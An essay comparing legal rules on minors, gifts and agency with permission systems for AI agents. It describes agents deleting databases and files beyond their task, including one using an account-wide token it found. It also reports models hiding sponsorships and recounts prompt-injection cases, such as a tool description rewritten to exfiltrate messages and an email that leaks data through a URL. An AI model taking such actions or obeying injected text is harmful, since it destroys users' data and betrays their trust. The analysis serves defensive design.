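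Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law presumes an agent who owes undivided loyalty to a principal. With an AI agent, one company may train the model, another host it and a third build the application, and each influences what the agent does in ways the user can't see. They cite tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Outsiders can also influence an agent. In another study they cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other sensitive information after someone other than the owner called the request urgent.

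Divided loyalty is a problem for both the three-way rule and the authority test. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* describes a user who wants a phonograph for under $450. Because the agent's maker has a deal with one shop, the agent buys the phonograph there for $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The purchase is within the agent's authority. Under the three-way rule, the agent would have to ask first, but a user who saw a price $100 below the limit would probably say yes.

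The older law has a partial remedy. The Majalla does not let an agent sell his own goods to his principal, and section 181 of the German code generally bars agents from making contracts with themselves on the principal's behalf. A permission system could require disclosure whenever the agent's maker earns money from a sale. Someone other than the agent would have to disclose this, since a disloyal agent might leave it out.

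Cheong and colleagues make a strong case against giving an agent broad discretion and relying on the law to remedy any harm afterwards. Their argument is weaker against limits that ordinary software can check, such as a maximum price or a list of approved recipients. A $100 limit works whether or not the agent is loyal. Implied authority is more vulnerable, because a model has to interpret what the user meant, and the company that supplies the model may have its own interests.

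## Are any agent actions purely beneficial?

Accepting a gift is the law's standard example of something a child may do alone. Under Article 853 of the Ottoman Majalla, in *Book VII. Gift*, a gift to a discerning minor is complete once the minor takes delivery, even if the minor has a guardian. Article 967 treats the acceptance as purely beneficial, so the minor doesn't need the guardian's permission.

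An AI agent regularly accepts free things from strangers, such as messages and invitations to its user, web pages, and software packages. Most are useful, but attackers also commonly use them to reach an agent, because someone who can't log in to the user's computer can still send the user an email.

### Why gifts are riskier for an agent

The law has long dealt with gifts that carry conditions. Article 855 of the Majalla lets a donor demand something in return, and the condition binds the recipient. In one of its examples, a person gives away real property on condition that the recipient supports them for life. Grigoleit and Herresthal treat a gift as legally disadvantageous if it carries a special burden or if the recipient is likely to have to return it, so a German minor would need consent to accept. In these cases, a guardian can find the danger by reading the terms of the gift.

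For an agent, the danger often comes from the material it receives. A ten-year-old can ignore a letter telling her to hand over her bicycle, but a language model might obey such a letter. In *Explaining prompt injection*, Rijo (2026) explains that a model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text. Nothing in that sequence marks which parts are the developer's instructions and which are material to read. Developers are getting better at training models to ignore instructions in a stranger's email, but a model has to make the distinction each time and can get it wrong.

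The recipient of an ordinary gift can also turn it down, but an agent usually has to read a message to find out whether it is useful, and by then the text has already reached the model. An invitation can have a delayed effect, because its title stays in the calendar and the assistant may not read it until it next looks for a free afternoon.

Once an agent installs a malicious software package, the package can do harm without having to fool the model. Installation often runs some of the package's code immediately, with the same access to files and passwords as the user. A package may also bring in dozens of others that it depends on, and an attacker needs to control only one of them. Even a package that was safe when the agent chose it can become dangerous with its next update. The agent can't tell any of this from the package's name, description or price of zero.

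### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. A free tool that offered a random fact of the day ran alongside a legitimate tool for sending WhatsApp messages. After a while, the free tool's description changed to include instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker's number while appearing to send an ordinary message.

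The user never had to approve the malicious tool, because the attack worked through the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved. A permission system that classified the fact of the day as purely beneficial would have been correct at first.

Reco, a security vendor, tested a customer-records agent running Claude Fable 5. It planted a fake internal note in a potential customer's record, with an instruction to look up a different company's deals. The agent's own instructions were to treat the contents of records as data and never to follow orders in them. The agent ran the search anyway, and told the user it was making sure they didn't "step on an existing deal". A vendor has an interest in finding such failures, but the case matters here because the action the attacker wanted was a read, so a read-only label on the search would have been accurate.

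*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Anthropic's Chrome extension and an agent's memory. Attacks on memory are worrying because text an agent stores today can influence a task next week, after the user has given the agent more access.

These were all researchers' demonstrations, but attacks also occur in ordinary use. SmarterArticles cites the security company Check Point, whose detections of injected instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Some of that rise could come from better detection, but an agent that reads hundreds of documents a week is likely to encounter an attack eventually.

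### How often attacks succeed

Browser agents are a good test because they read web pages written by strangers and can also act on them. Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences a browser agent can exploit its ability to fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, describes 129 simulated browser tasks in which the agent always encountered an attack written by a professional. The attacker had ten attempts at each task, and software checked whether the agent followed the injected instruction. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, reports results from a revised set of 110 tasks. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before acting.

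| Model | Tasks | Successful attempts without safeguards | Tasks broken at least once without safeguards | Tasks broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 | 31.5% | 81 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, revised test | 110 | 2.09% | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 110 | 6.04% | 18 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 110 | 2.64% | 10 | 0 |

Auto mode adds two safeguards, and an attack has to get past both. A probe inspects web pages and other tool results before the model acts on them, and the classifier checks the actions that follow.

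The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rightly treats the zero as important, but also recalls OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. If the 129 tasks were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, zero successful attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. For the revised test, the attackers developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they had not tuned them to defeat auto mode.

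A better attacker can greatly increase the measured success rate. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding tasks, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. An earlier version of the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts without safeguards. A newer version, with longer and more varied training, succeeded in 90.93%. Adding the probe reduced this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once on every task. Anthropic thinks the test favors the attacker far more than real conditions do, since real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target. The test also left out the classifier that checks actions, so it doesn't measure auto mode as a whole. Still, both versions attacked the same model on the same tasks, so a low success rate may partly reflect a weak attacker.

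Fable 5.1 did better against the new attacker, at 56.87% without the probe and 12.80% with it. All the successful attacks came from requests that Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards had redirected to the older Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that compares models from different companies, using 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker with fifteen attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

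Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports similar or better resistance than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the newer model is worse than Opus 5 at resisting instructions in text that users paste in themselves. If a user pasted in a letter from the heating company and asked what it meant, any instruction hidden in the letter would arrive as part of the user's own message, where a permission system checks for the user's authorisation.

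### How harmless actions combine to leak data

Reading private data, reading a stranger's text and contacting the outside world can each be harmless. Anthropic warns that prompt injection is especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and act for the user, because an attacker can use one ability to exploit the other.

Suppose the user asks the household assistant to find out when the heating engineer can come. The mailbox contains last year's invoice, with a note telling the engineer where to find the spare key. It also contains a new message from a burglar posing as the heating company. Hidden text in the message instructs any AI assistant to check for appointments on a web page and to include the customer's address and access arrangements in the URL.

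| Step | What the assistant does | Label on the action alone | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the mailbox for "boiler" and reads the invoice | Read; run | The assistant has the address and the location of the key |
| 2 | Opens the new message | Read; run | The burglar's instruction has reached the model |
| 3 | Opens the web page | Read; run | The burglar's server has recorded the address and the location of the key |

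In the test of twelve actions, the three-way rule classed actions of all three types as purely beneficial. Yet the leak needs all three steps, because without the first there would be nothing to steal, without the second the assistant would have no reason to visit the page, and without the third the information would have stayed in the mailbox. Labeling a single action can't capture this dependence, since visiting the same site would be harmless if the assistant had never seen the invoice.

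Relabeling the third step wouldn't solve the problem neatly. If every visit to a web page counted as a disclosure, the assistant would have to ask before opening each page. If only some visits counted, the software would need to track what the assistant had read and check whether the web address contained any of it.

German lawyers faced a similar problem with gifts of land. Suppose parents want to give their daughter a house with a tenant in it. Their promise only benefits her, so no independent guardian has to review it. The transfer then merely carries out a valid promise, which on a literal reading of the code the parents may do while acting for both sides. The daughter therefore becomes a landlord with liabilities that nobody independent has considered.

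Grigoleit and Herresthal describe two ways to prevent this. Germany's Federal Court of Justice used to assess the promise and the transfer together, so the burden of the transfer already counted against the promise, but it has since moved away from that approach. Grigoleit and Herresthal prefer to assess the two steps separately but require an independent guardian for the transfer, because the transfer creates the burden.

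Permission systems use versions of both approaches. Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action and also takes the agent's earlier tool calls as input. OpenAI's browser rules apply the check at the last step and count visiting the address as sending the information. This check would catch the theft of the key's location if the software detected the location in the address, which is harder when it is disguised. In Anthropic's test of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, many of them disguised, auto mode's classifier missed 5.7%.

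Software could also record when an agent has read private data and when it has read text from an outsider. Once both had happened, the agent would need approval for any action that could send information out. This rule is simple to enforce because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the attack. But the household assistant would meet both conditions after a single look at the inbox, and would then have to ask before opening any web page for the rest of the task.

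### Every action costs something

Even without an attacker, an agent's actions use money, time or attention. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading a 10,000-token web page costs about eight cents. An assistant that read 500 such pages about boilers overnight would cost its user $40, plus the cost of anything it wrote. That is close to the €40 purchase that needed approval among the twelve test actions.

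Reading can have other small downsides. Opening an email may mark it as read, so the user overlooks it. It may also load an image from the sender's server, which lets the sender know that somebody has opened the message. And the user has to spend time on whatever the assistant reports.

If "purely beneficial" means that an action has no downside at all, no agent action qualifies. The first group would then be empty, and the agent would need approval even to check the calendar.

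### A cut-off for small and remote disadvantages

German law avoided the same result by disregarding slight and remote burdens. The tests proposed for identifying these burdens have rather different consequences for agents.

Grigoleit and Herresthal object that the test of whether a burden arises directly from the transaction is vague and isn't particularly connected to the danger to the minor. The test would work even worse for agents. Reading an email doesn't directly cause a password to be stolen, because the agent has to do something else first, so the test would exclude the danger that matters most.

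The Federal Court of Justice's distinction between losing the gift and having to pay from other assets is more useful. For an agent, the equivalent question is whether a free item could only turn out to be worthless or could also affect the user's other files, accounts and money.

Whether an action is purely beneficial depends on what else the agent can reach. A bad software package can only waste time in a sealed environment with no private data, but on the user's own computer it can steal passwords. An email from a burglar can do little harm if the agent reading it has no other information and no way to contact anyone. Someone deciding whether a gift to a child is purely beneficial can examine the gift alone, checking whether it carries a burden. For an agent, they would also have to check what the agent can access and do.

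The eight cents for reading a web page would meet the Court's standard of a slight and limited burden, as land tax did. The $40 night of research is closer to a contribution to local roadworks, which Grigoleit and Herresthal think can be large enough to count. A spending limit would keep reading costs within the Court's standard.

A low success rate isn't enough for prompt injection to meet the standard. Land tax is a certain but small loss, whereas a successful injection, though unlikely, could empty an account. The risk also accumulates over repeated attacks. Suppose an agent meets one attack a day and each has a one in a thousand chance of success, roughly the rate for a single attempt against Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's benchmark. Over a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. This is only an illustration, since most real attacks are probably weaker than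 the benchmark's and auto mode would stop some of them. But a cut-off designed for a child who accepts a few gifts a year can fail for an agent that accepts thousands.

A sensible cut-off for agents would therefore disregard a downside only if something outside the model limits the worst outcome, both for one action and for the whole task. It could use a closed list, as the German courts do, of downsides to disregard, such as reading charges up to a daily limit or the exposure of the user's network address to a website. The list would not include the risk of a stranger taking control of the agent, however small that risk is.

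### Reading in a closed environment

Some reading could pass even this test. Suppose the user wants the assistant to go through a folder of old bills and work out how much heating has cost each year. The action can count as purely beneficial under five conditions:

1. The agent works on a copy or has read-only access, so it can't change the originals. The operating system enforces this, because a provider's label on a tool could be wrong.
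2. The agent has no network connection, no passwords and no tool that contacts anyone. It can't open web pages either, since a web address can carry data out.
3. Nothing the agent has read carries over into a later task with wider access. It stores no memories and can't edit its own settings.
4. The software stops the agent when it reaches a limit on money or time.
5. The results go only to the user, or to other software in a fixed format that leaves no room for instructions, such as a date and an amount.

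Codex already meets most of the second condition by default when it runs on OpenAI's computers.

A dishonest bill could still contain hidden text that makes the assistant report a false total or give the wrong bank account for the next payment. The environment can't prevent that, but the user loses money only by making a payment, which is a separate, mixed action that needs approval. The remaining danger is that the user trusts the summary and approves the payment.

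Reading under these conditions is more like what German lawyers call a neutral transaction than like a gift. A neutral transaction neither improves nor worsens a minor's legal position, and the prevailing opinion is that minors can carry it out alone because it doesn't endanger their assets. Accepting a gift is the law's clearest example of a purely beneficial act, but for an agent it qualifies only if the gift arrives inside the same closed environment.

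The conditions exclude most of what makes the household assistant useful, since it can't book an engineer without contacting one. It could still meet them for part of the job by reading the old bills in a closed environment, then searching for engineers in a separate session that contains nothing from the bills. Outside such an environment, designers may still let an agent read without asking, as Claude Code does with ordinary files. They are then relying on other safeguards to check what the agent does next, so the reading is only as safe as those safeguards.

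## Are any agent actions purely harmful, and can they be made void?

The three-way rule treats deleting a folder with no backup and donating €100 as purely harmful. It would treat cancelling a non-refundable hotel booking the same way, since the user gives up a room they have already paid for. The household assistant could therefore never do any of these, even at its user's request. Yet people often delete old letters for privacy, give to charity because they care about the cause, and cancel a hotel room they can't use so that someone else can have it.

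### Why an adult owner can approve a loss

A guardian can't approve a gift from a child because the guardian must act to the child's advantage. An adult who owns the money has no such duty, and can decide that a charity needs their €100 more than they do without having to convince anyone else.

In Egypt, *Law No. 131 of 1948 Concerning the Issuance of the Civil Code* restricts adults who waste their property, known as prodigals, by applying the rules for discerning minors to them, but only after a guardianship order is registered. Earlier acts stand unless they result from exploitation or collusion. Even after the order, a court can authorise a prodigal to make a will or an endowment, both of which give property away. An assistant that refused every donation would therefore be stricter with an ordinary user than Egyptian courts are with a prodigal.

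The exception for exploitation matters for agents. If a swindler has talked an elderly user into "donating" her savings, her request is clear but shouldn't be trusted, so the assistant would have good reason to question the payment. Blocking all donations would be a crude way to catch such cases.

### Actions that no user can authorise

Some acts are void even for adults of sound mind, whether or not they reduce anyone's estate. Under the Egyptian code, a contract is void if its subject matter or purpose offends public policy or morals. Dealings in a living person's inheritance are generally void even if that person consents, and nobody can renounce their personal freedom.

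Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a gas inspector $200 to pass a dangerous boiler. The user would save money, because a new boiler costs far more. Under the test of benefit and harm, the payment is a mixed act that the user may approve. But it is a bribe, and the user's approval can't make it lawful. An unconditional block is therefore justified by the limits of the user's authority, and whether the user would lose by an act doesn't reliably show where those limits are.

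Companies also set blocks that users can't lift. Anthropic bars its Chrome extension from making purchases or permanently deleting anything, whatever the user has allowed, though users can still do both themselves. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex always rejects actions that it rates as critical risks. These blocks mostly reflect how far a developer trusts its product, not a judgment that the actions are always harmful, so they may loosen as the product improves.

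Toolmakers can also block actions. Prisma, whose software helps programmers work with databases, tells agents never to reset a database or delete data without a person's explicit confirmation. It makes an exception for a throwaway database created for the current task, where deletion is intended. The same command can destroy a business or clear away test data, so the type of an action reveals little about whether it is harmful. Version 8 of Prisma's software is stricter and has no reset command at all, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. This removes the easiest way to delete the data, though an agent with access to the database might still find another.

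Employers and team administrators can set limits for everyone below them. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes how Railway, which hosts software and databases, lets an administrator stop other members from giving a project a public web address or opening a public network connection to it. These actions don't destroy anything, but they could expose private data.

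The legal prohibitions are the only ones that no one involved can lift. Who can lift the others depends on who set them, and a designer should tell users who that is, so that a blocked user knows whether to ask an administrator, do the job personally or give up.

### Why software can't make a deletion void

Suppose a ten-year-old gives her bicycle to an adult neighbour. The gift is void, so the neighbour doesn't become the owner, but the bicycle stays in his garage until someone returns it. If he has already crushed it for scrap, calling the gift void won't restore it. The Egyptian code allows equivalent compensation in such cases.

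Most tool calls, such as deleting a file or uploading a photograph, are factual acts, like crushing the bicycle. Some are also legal acts. An email that accepts a builder's quotation may create a contract, and a court could later rule that the contract was void. Even then, the builder would have read the email and might have ordered the bricks.

If the victim of a harmful factual act asks, an Egyptian court may order the person responsible to restore things to their former state instead of paying money. But the court can only order what is possible, so it could require someone to rebuild a wall but not to recover photographs that no longer exist.

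In practice, instead of declaring an action void, designers of permission systems can prevent it or make sure that somebody can undo it. Recent accidents show what happens when both safeguards are missing, and how much difference one of them can make.

### What agents deleted in 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was running in the code editor Cursor, reportedly with Claude Opus 4.6, and was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing. The deletion also erased the backups stored with the database and disrupted the rental businesses.

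Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token, a kind of digital key, on the user's computer and used it to tell Railway to delete the storage volume that held the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. Railway's servers deleted the volume at once, but someone who deleted it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

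The difference between the two routes had already surprised at least one other customer, who lost a volume on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that deletion by direct command was immediate and permanent, as documented, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website.

PocketOS was luckier: Railway restored its data after the company had at first heard that it was beyond recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions by direct command, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

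William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, similarly avoided a permanent loss in November. He asked Claude to do the routine job of renumbering pages, and nothing stopped it from deleting his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach.

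A case from September shows why instructions alone are a weak safeguard. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that rate, about 466 a second. Cross adds that the developer had told it to change only a test copy. But the copy involved a Windows directory junction, which makes a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one, and Claude misjudged where the copy ended. The developer needed the operating system to enforce a boundary, because the deletions were too fast for a person watching the screen to enforce one.

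The worst outcome was in television, where an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Months of work were lost and the show couldn't air, so the makers evidently had no copy they could restore in time.

News reports favour dramatic failures, so we can't use these four cases to estimate how often agents delete things by mistake. But they suggest that the size of the agent's error matters less than whether a copy survives somewhere the agent can't access. Baude lost a year's work but soon got it back, while the television team lost months of work and missed a broadcast.

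### Holding an action until it is safe to release

The surest way to prevent an agent from deleting something is to withhold the access it would need. If the PocketOS agent had found only a token for the staging environment, its mistake would have affected only that environment. But withholding access also rules out every good use of it. A less drastic method, also called staging, is to have software accept the agent's request but hold back its effect until a later check.

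*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) stages only the actions that need it. Suppose an agent has to book a flight, a hotel and a hire car, and then send a confirmation email. Atomix lets the agent make the three bookings immediately because the software can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a fee. It holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email and treats the bookings as final.

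Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or timed out or a final check had rejected the plan. They compared Atomix with other recovery methods.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Hold the email until the whole task is ready (Atomix) | 0 |
| Return to a saved point and try again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong category | 300 |
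| Act at once and compensate afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't succeed by blocking everything. Two other methods that held emails back also let no unwanted emails out, which suggests that holding them back explains the result, rather than anything specific to Atomix. In the third row, most of the protection disappeared once somebody had put the email in the wrong category, which is a risk for any system that sorts actions into categories.

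Atomix releases an email once the rest of the task is complete, without checking whether sending it is a good idea. If the assistant had written to a burglar with the location of the spare key, that message would have gone out too. Designers can add their own check at that point. The software in *Cordon* (2026) has one built in. It releases held actions only if they fit the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy, and only if it can still restore the local files and data. That is closer to what a guardian does, though somebody still has to work out what the user intended.

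Staging also works only for requests that pass through the software. The PocketOS agent wrote its own command and sent it straight to Railway, so a queue on the programmer's computer would have caught it only if the queue covered all network traffic. Railway's own delay is more robust because it applies where the data is stored, however the command arrives.

Even a well-designed queue can't release two irreversible actions as a single step. The assistant might pay the heating engineer's $60 deposit and then find that it can't send the message confirming the appointment. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) shows that software layered on top of the tools can't remove this problem. The payment and email services would both have to support a preparatory step, in which each guarantees that it will act when it receives a final signal, and few ordinary services support this.

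The same work describes a more common problem, in which the assistant sends the deposit but the connection drops before the bank replies. If the assistant tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes success, the engineer may never get the money. If it requests a refund, it may be trying to reverse a payment that never happened, and if it gives up, the user may be $60 poorer with no appointment. The bank can solve this by offering a reliable status check, or by recognising a repeated request and returning the original result. Until the assistant knows whether the payment went through, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) recommends counting the money as spent, so that the agent can't exceed its budget by mistake.

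### What an undo can and can't reach

Software that undoes actions usually keeps a record of each step and a way to reverse it. Kang and colleagues describe one such system, STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions. STRATUS saves the state at the start of each group of actions and uses a severity score to determine whether to keep or reverse the changes.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring things exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The accidents of 2026 failed different requirements. The television team had no usable record. PocketOS depended on Railway to restore its data, and its customers had already felt the disruption. Baude's case seems to have met all three, which is why it did no lasting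 harm.

Sent messages and disclosed secrets fail the third requirement, although the user can sometimes limit the damage, for example by replacing a leaked password or moving the spare key. A leaked medical history can't be replaced. In their draft labels for 536 tools, Waghmare and Sufi classed 203 as having some lasting effect, and 115 of those, or 57%, as irreversible. These are one team's judgements about a particular set of tools, but if they are even roughly right, a large share of actions with lasting effects can't be undone.

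An undo can also erase other people's later work, in databases as well as in files. In one database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database's original state but lost the row. Another test used Git, the standard software for keeping versions of code. The documented way to reverse a commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of an unfinished merge between two versions. Designers therefore have to test an undo under the conditions in which people will need it.

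When Waghmare and Sufi made the backup unavailable in their file tests, the system withheld the edit each time. This is a good default, because an agent can't back up the original version of a file after overwriting it.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep long-term memories, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it examined and that reversing effects in the outside world is even rarer. An agent might discover in June that it has relied since March on a false bank account number that an attacker planted. Unless it recorded which payments depended on that number, nobody will know which ones to try to recover.

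Services could make this easier by stating in advance what they can reverse. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every service offer an undo command alongside each ordinary one and report any conditions, such as a deadline. If a flight can be cancelled within two hours and the hotel within a day, the agent would know that it can undo the whole trip only within two hours. Some services might reverse an action but keep the payment, and others might offer no undo. The proposal would need many companies to cooperate, but even knowing that a service offers no undo would help a permission system decide when to ask for approval.

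### Ask first, or act and allow cancellation?

Holding an agent's action for approval works like a suspended contract under the Majalla or the German code, while letting it take effect at once but allowing an undo works like a voidable contract under Egyptian law. Railway's delayed deletion works like a voidable act with a deadline of 48 hours instead of several years.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) requires supervised agents at ExxonMobil, the oil company, to get a person's approval for an action unless somebody can reverse it or the company can limit the harm another way. The paper treats changes to version-controlled code as reversible, but not commands to a chemical plant.

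A rough calculation shows when each approach is better. Let *p* be the chance that the action is a mistake, and *n* the chance that somebody notices in time and the undo works. Let *u* be the cost of undoing the action and *L* the loss if the mistake stands. Acting first then has an expected cost of

*p* × [*n* × *u* + (1 − *n*) × *L*].

The designer can compare this with the burden of asking the user every time. The comparison overstates the benefit of asking because it assumes that the user always spots the mistake.

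Suppose the household assistant is about to email an insurance claim, with the user's bank details, to an address it found in the mailbox. There is a 1% chance that the address is wrong, in which case the loss would be $500. Nobody can unsend the email, so *n* is zero and sending it without asking costs an average of $5 (1% of $500). Checking the address takes the user half a minute, worth perhaps 50 cents, so the assistant should ask first.

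Now suppose the user wants the assistant to clear out 400 duplicate photographs. Checking them all before approving would take the user twenty minutes, worth about $10. The assistant could instead move them to a bin that keeps them for 30 days. Say there is a 5% chance that the batch includes a photograph the user wants, and an 80% chance that the user would notice it missing in time. Restoring it would cost $1 of the user's time, and losing it for good would be a $50 loss. The expected cost of acting first is 5% of (0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $50), or 54 cents, so letting the assistant go ahead is much cheaper. But if the photograph were irreplaceable and worth $1,000 to the user, the expected cost would be about $10, roughly the same as checking first.

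These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a designer should consider. Cancellation suits actions that are tedious to review and easy to reverse, if the deadline allows for how people behave. A 48-hour window is ample for a company that notices at once that its service is down, but useless to someone on holiday for a fortnight. The designer should also consider who loses out when an action is cancelled, such as the five heating engineers left with an empty afternoon.

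Software can also combine the two approaches in a way that none of the three codes does. It could hold a routine email for ten minutes and then send it unless the user objects. The email has no effect at first, like a suspended contract, but it is sent if the user says nothing, just as silence eventually confirms a contract in Egypt. The user doesn't have to approve every routine email, but is protected only if they are paying attention during those ten minutes.

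No form of cancellation works if the agent can destroy the means of undoing its actions. An assistant that deletes photographs and then empties the bin has made a reversible deletion permanent, and the PocketOS agent nearly did the same when its command also deleted the backups. The case for an unconditional block is therefore stronger here than for donations or ordinary deletions. An agent should have no access to the bin's "empty" command, the backups or the version history. Users sometimes have good reasons to erase these, such as privacy or a full disk, but so rarely that they can do it themselves.

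## Does asking for approval stop harmful actions?

The three-way rule puts most useful actions in the mixed group. Seven of the twelve actions compared earlier were in it, including the emails and payments the household assistant needs to get a boiler repaired. The rule relies on a guardian considering each one properly. A parent probably will when a child wants to sell a bicycle, because that happens once. A programmer using a coding agent may have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day, usually while trying to do something else.

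### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it also published an experiment on how well people review permission requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they answered Claude Code's requests in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring.

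Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have been barely safer than using the classifier alone.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after fifty or more other requests. The classifier's results didn't change with the length of the session.

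The experiment probably somewhat understates how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and had no files to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer whose own work was at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier that works from a long list of dangerous actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary requests the testers and the classifier refused in these sessions, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have caught every dangerous command.

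Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people can't safely approve an agent's every step, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection.

### Approval fatigue in ordinary use

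Figures from ordinary use are weaker evidence of the same problem. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests; in March it reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are for routine commands that a careful person would also approve. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests.

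Users may reject a plan only because they prefer another way of doing the job, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. It does suggest that users are willing to refuse when they have something worth thinking about. A plan shows what the agent intends to do across the whole task, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A request to run one command gives them much less to compare.

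Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This isn't a controlled comparison, because users chose their own mode and may have used each one for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

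Anthropic blames approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying close attention after many requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. It also cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but interrupt the agent more often. These users may have found watching the work more useful than answering requests.

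Users may approve a request without trusting the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep the work moving. It suggests that permission requests could show whether the user can recover from the action.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead under automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

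### Can better questions help?

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. Seven of the assistant's eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands.

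Several differences could explain this. The requests were in plain language, there were only eighteen of them, and more than a third were for an action the user hadn't asked for, so refusing must soon have seemed normal. In Anthropic's experiment, one bad request came among many good ones, which is closer to everyday use.

Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. Of the 34 people who approved each action individually, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but users are entitled to accept a favour. More worryingly, twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

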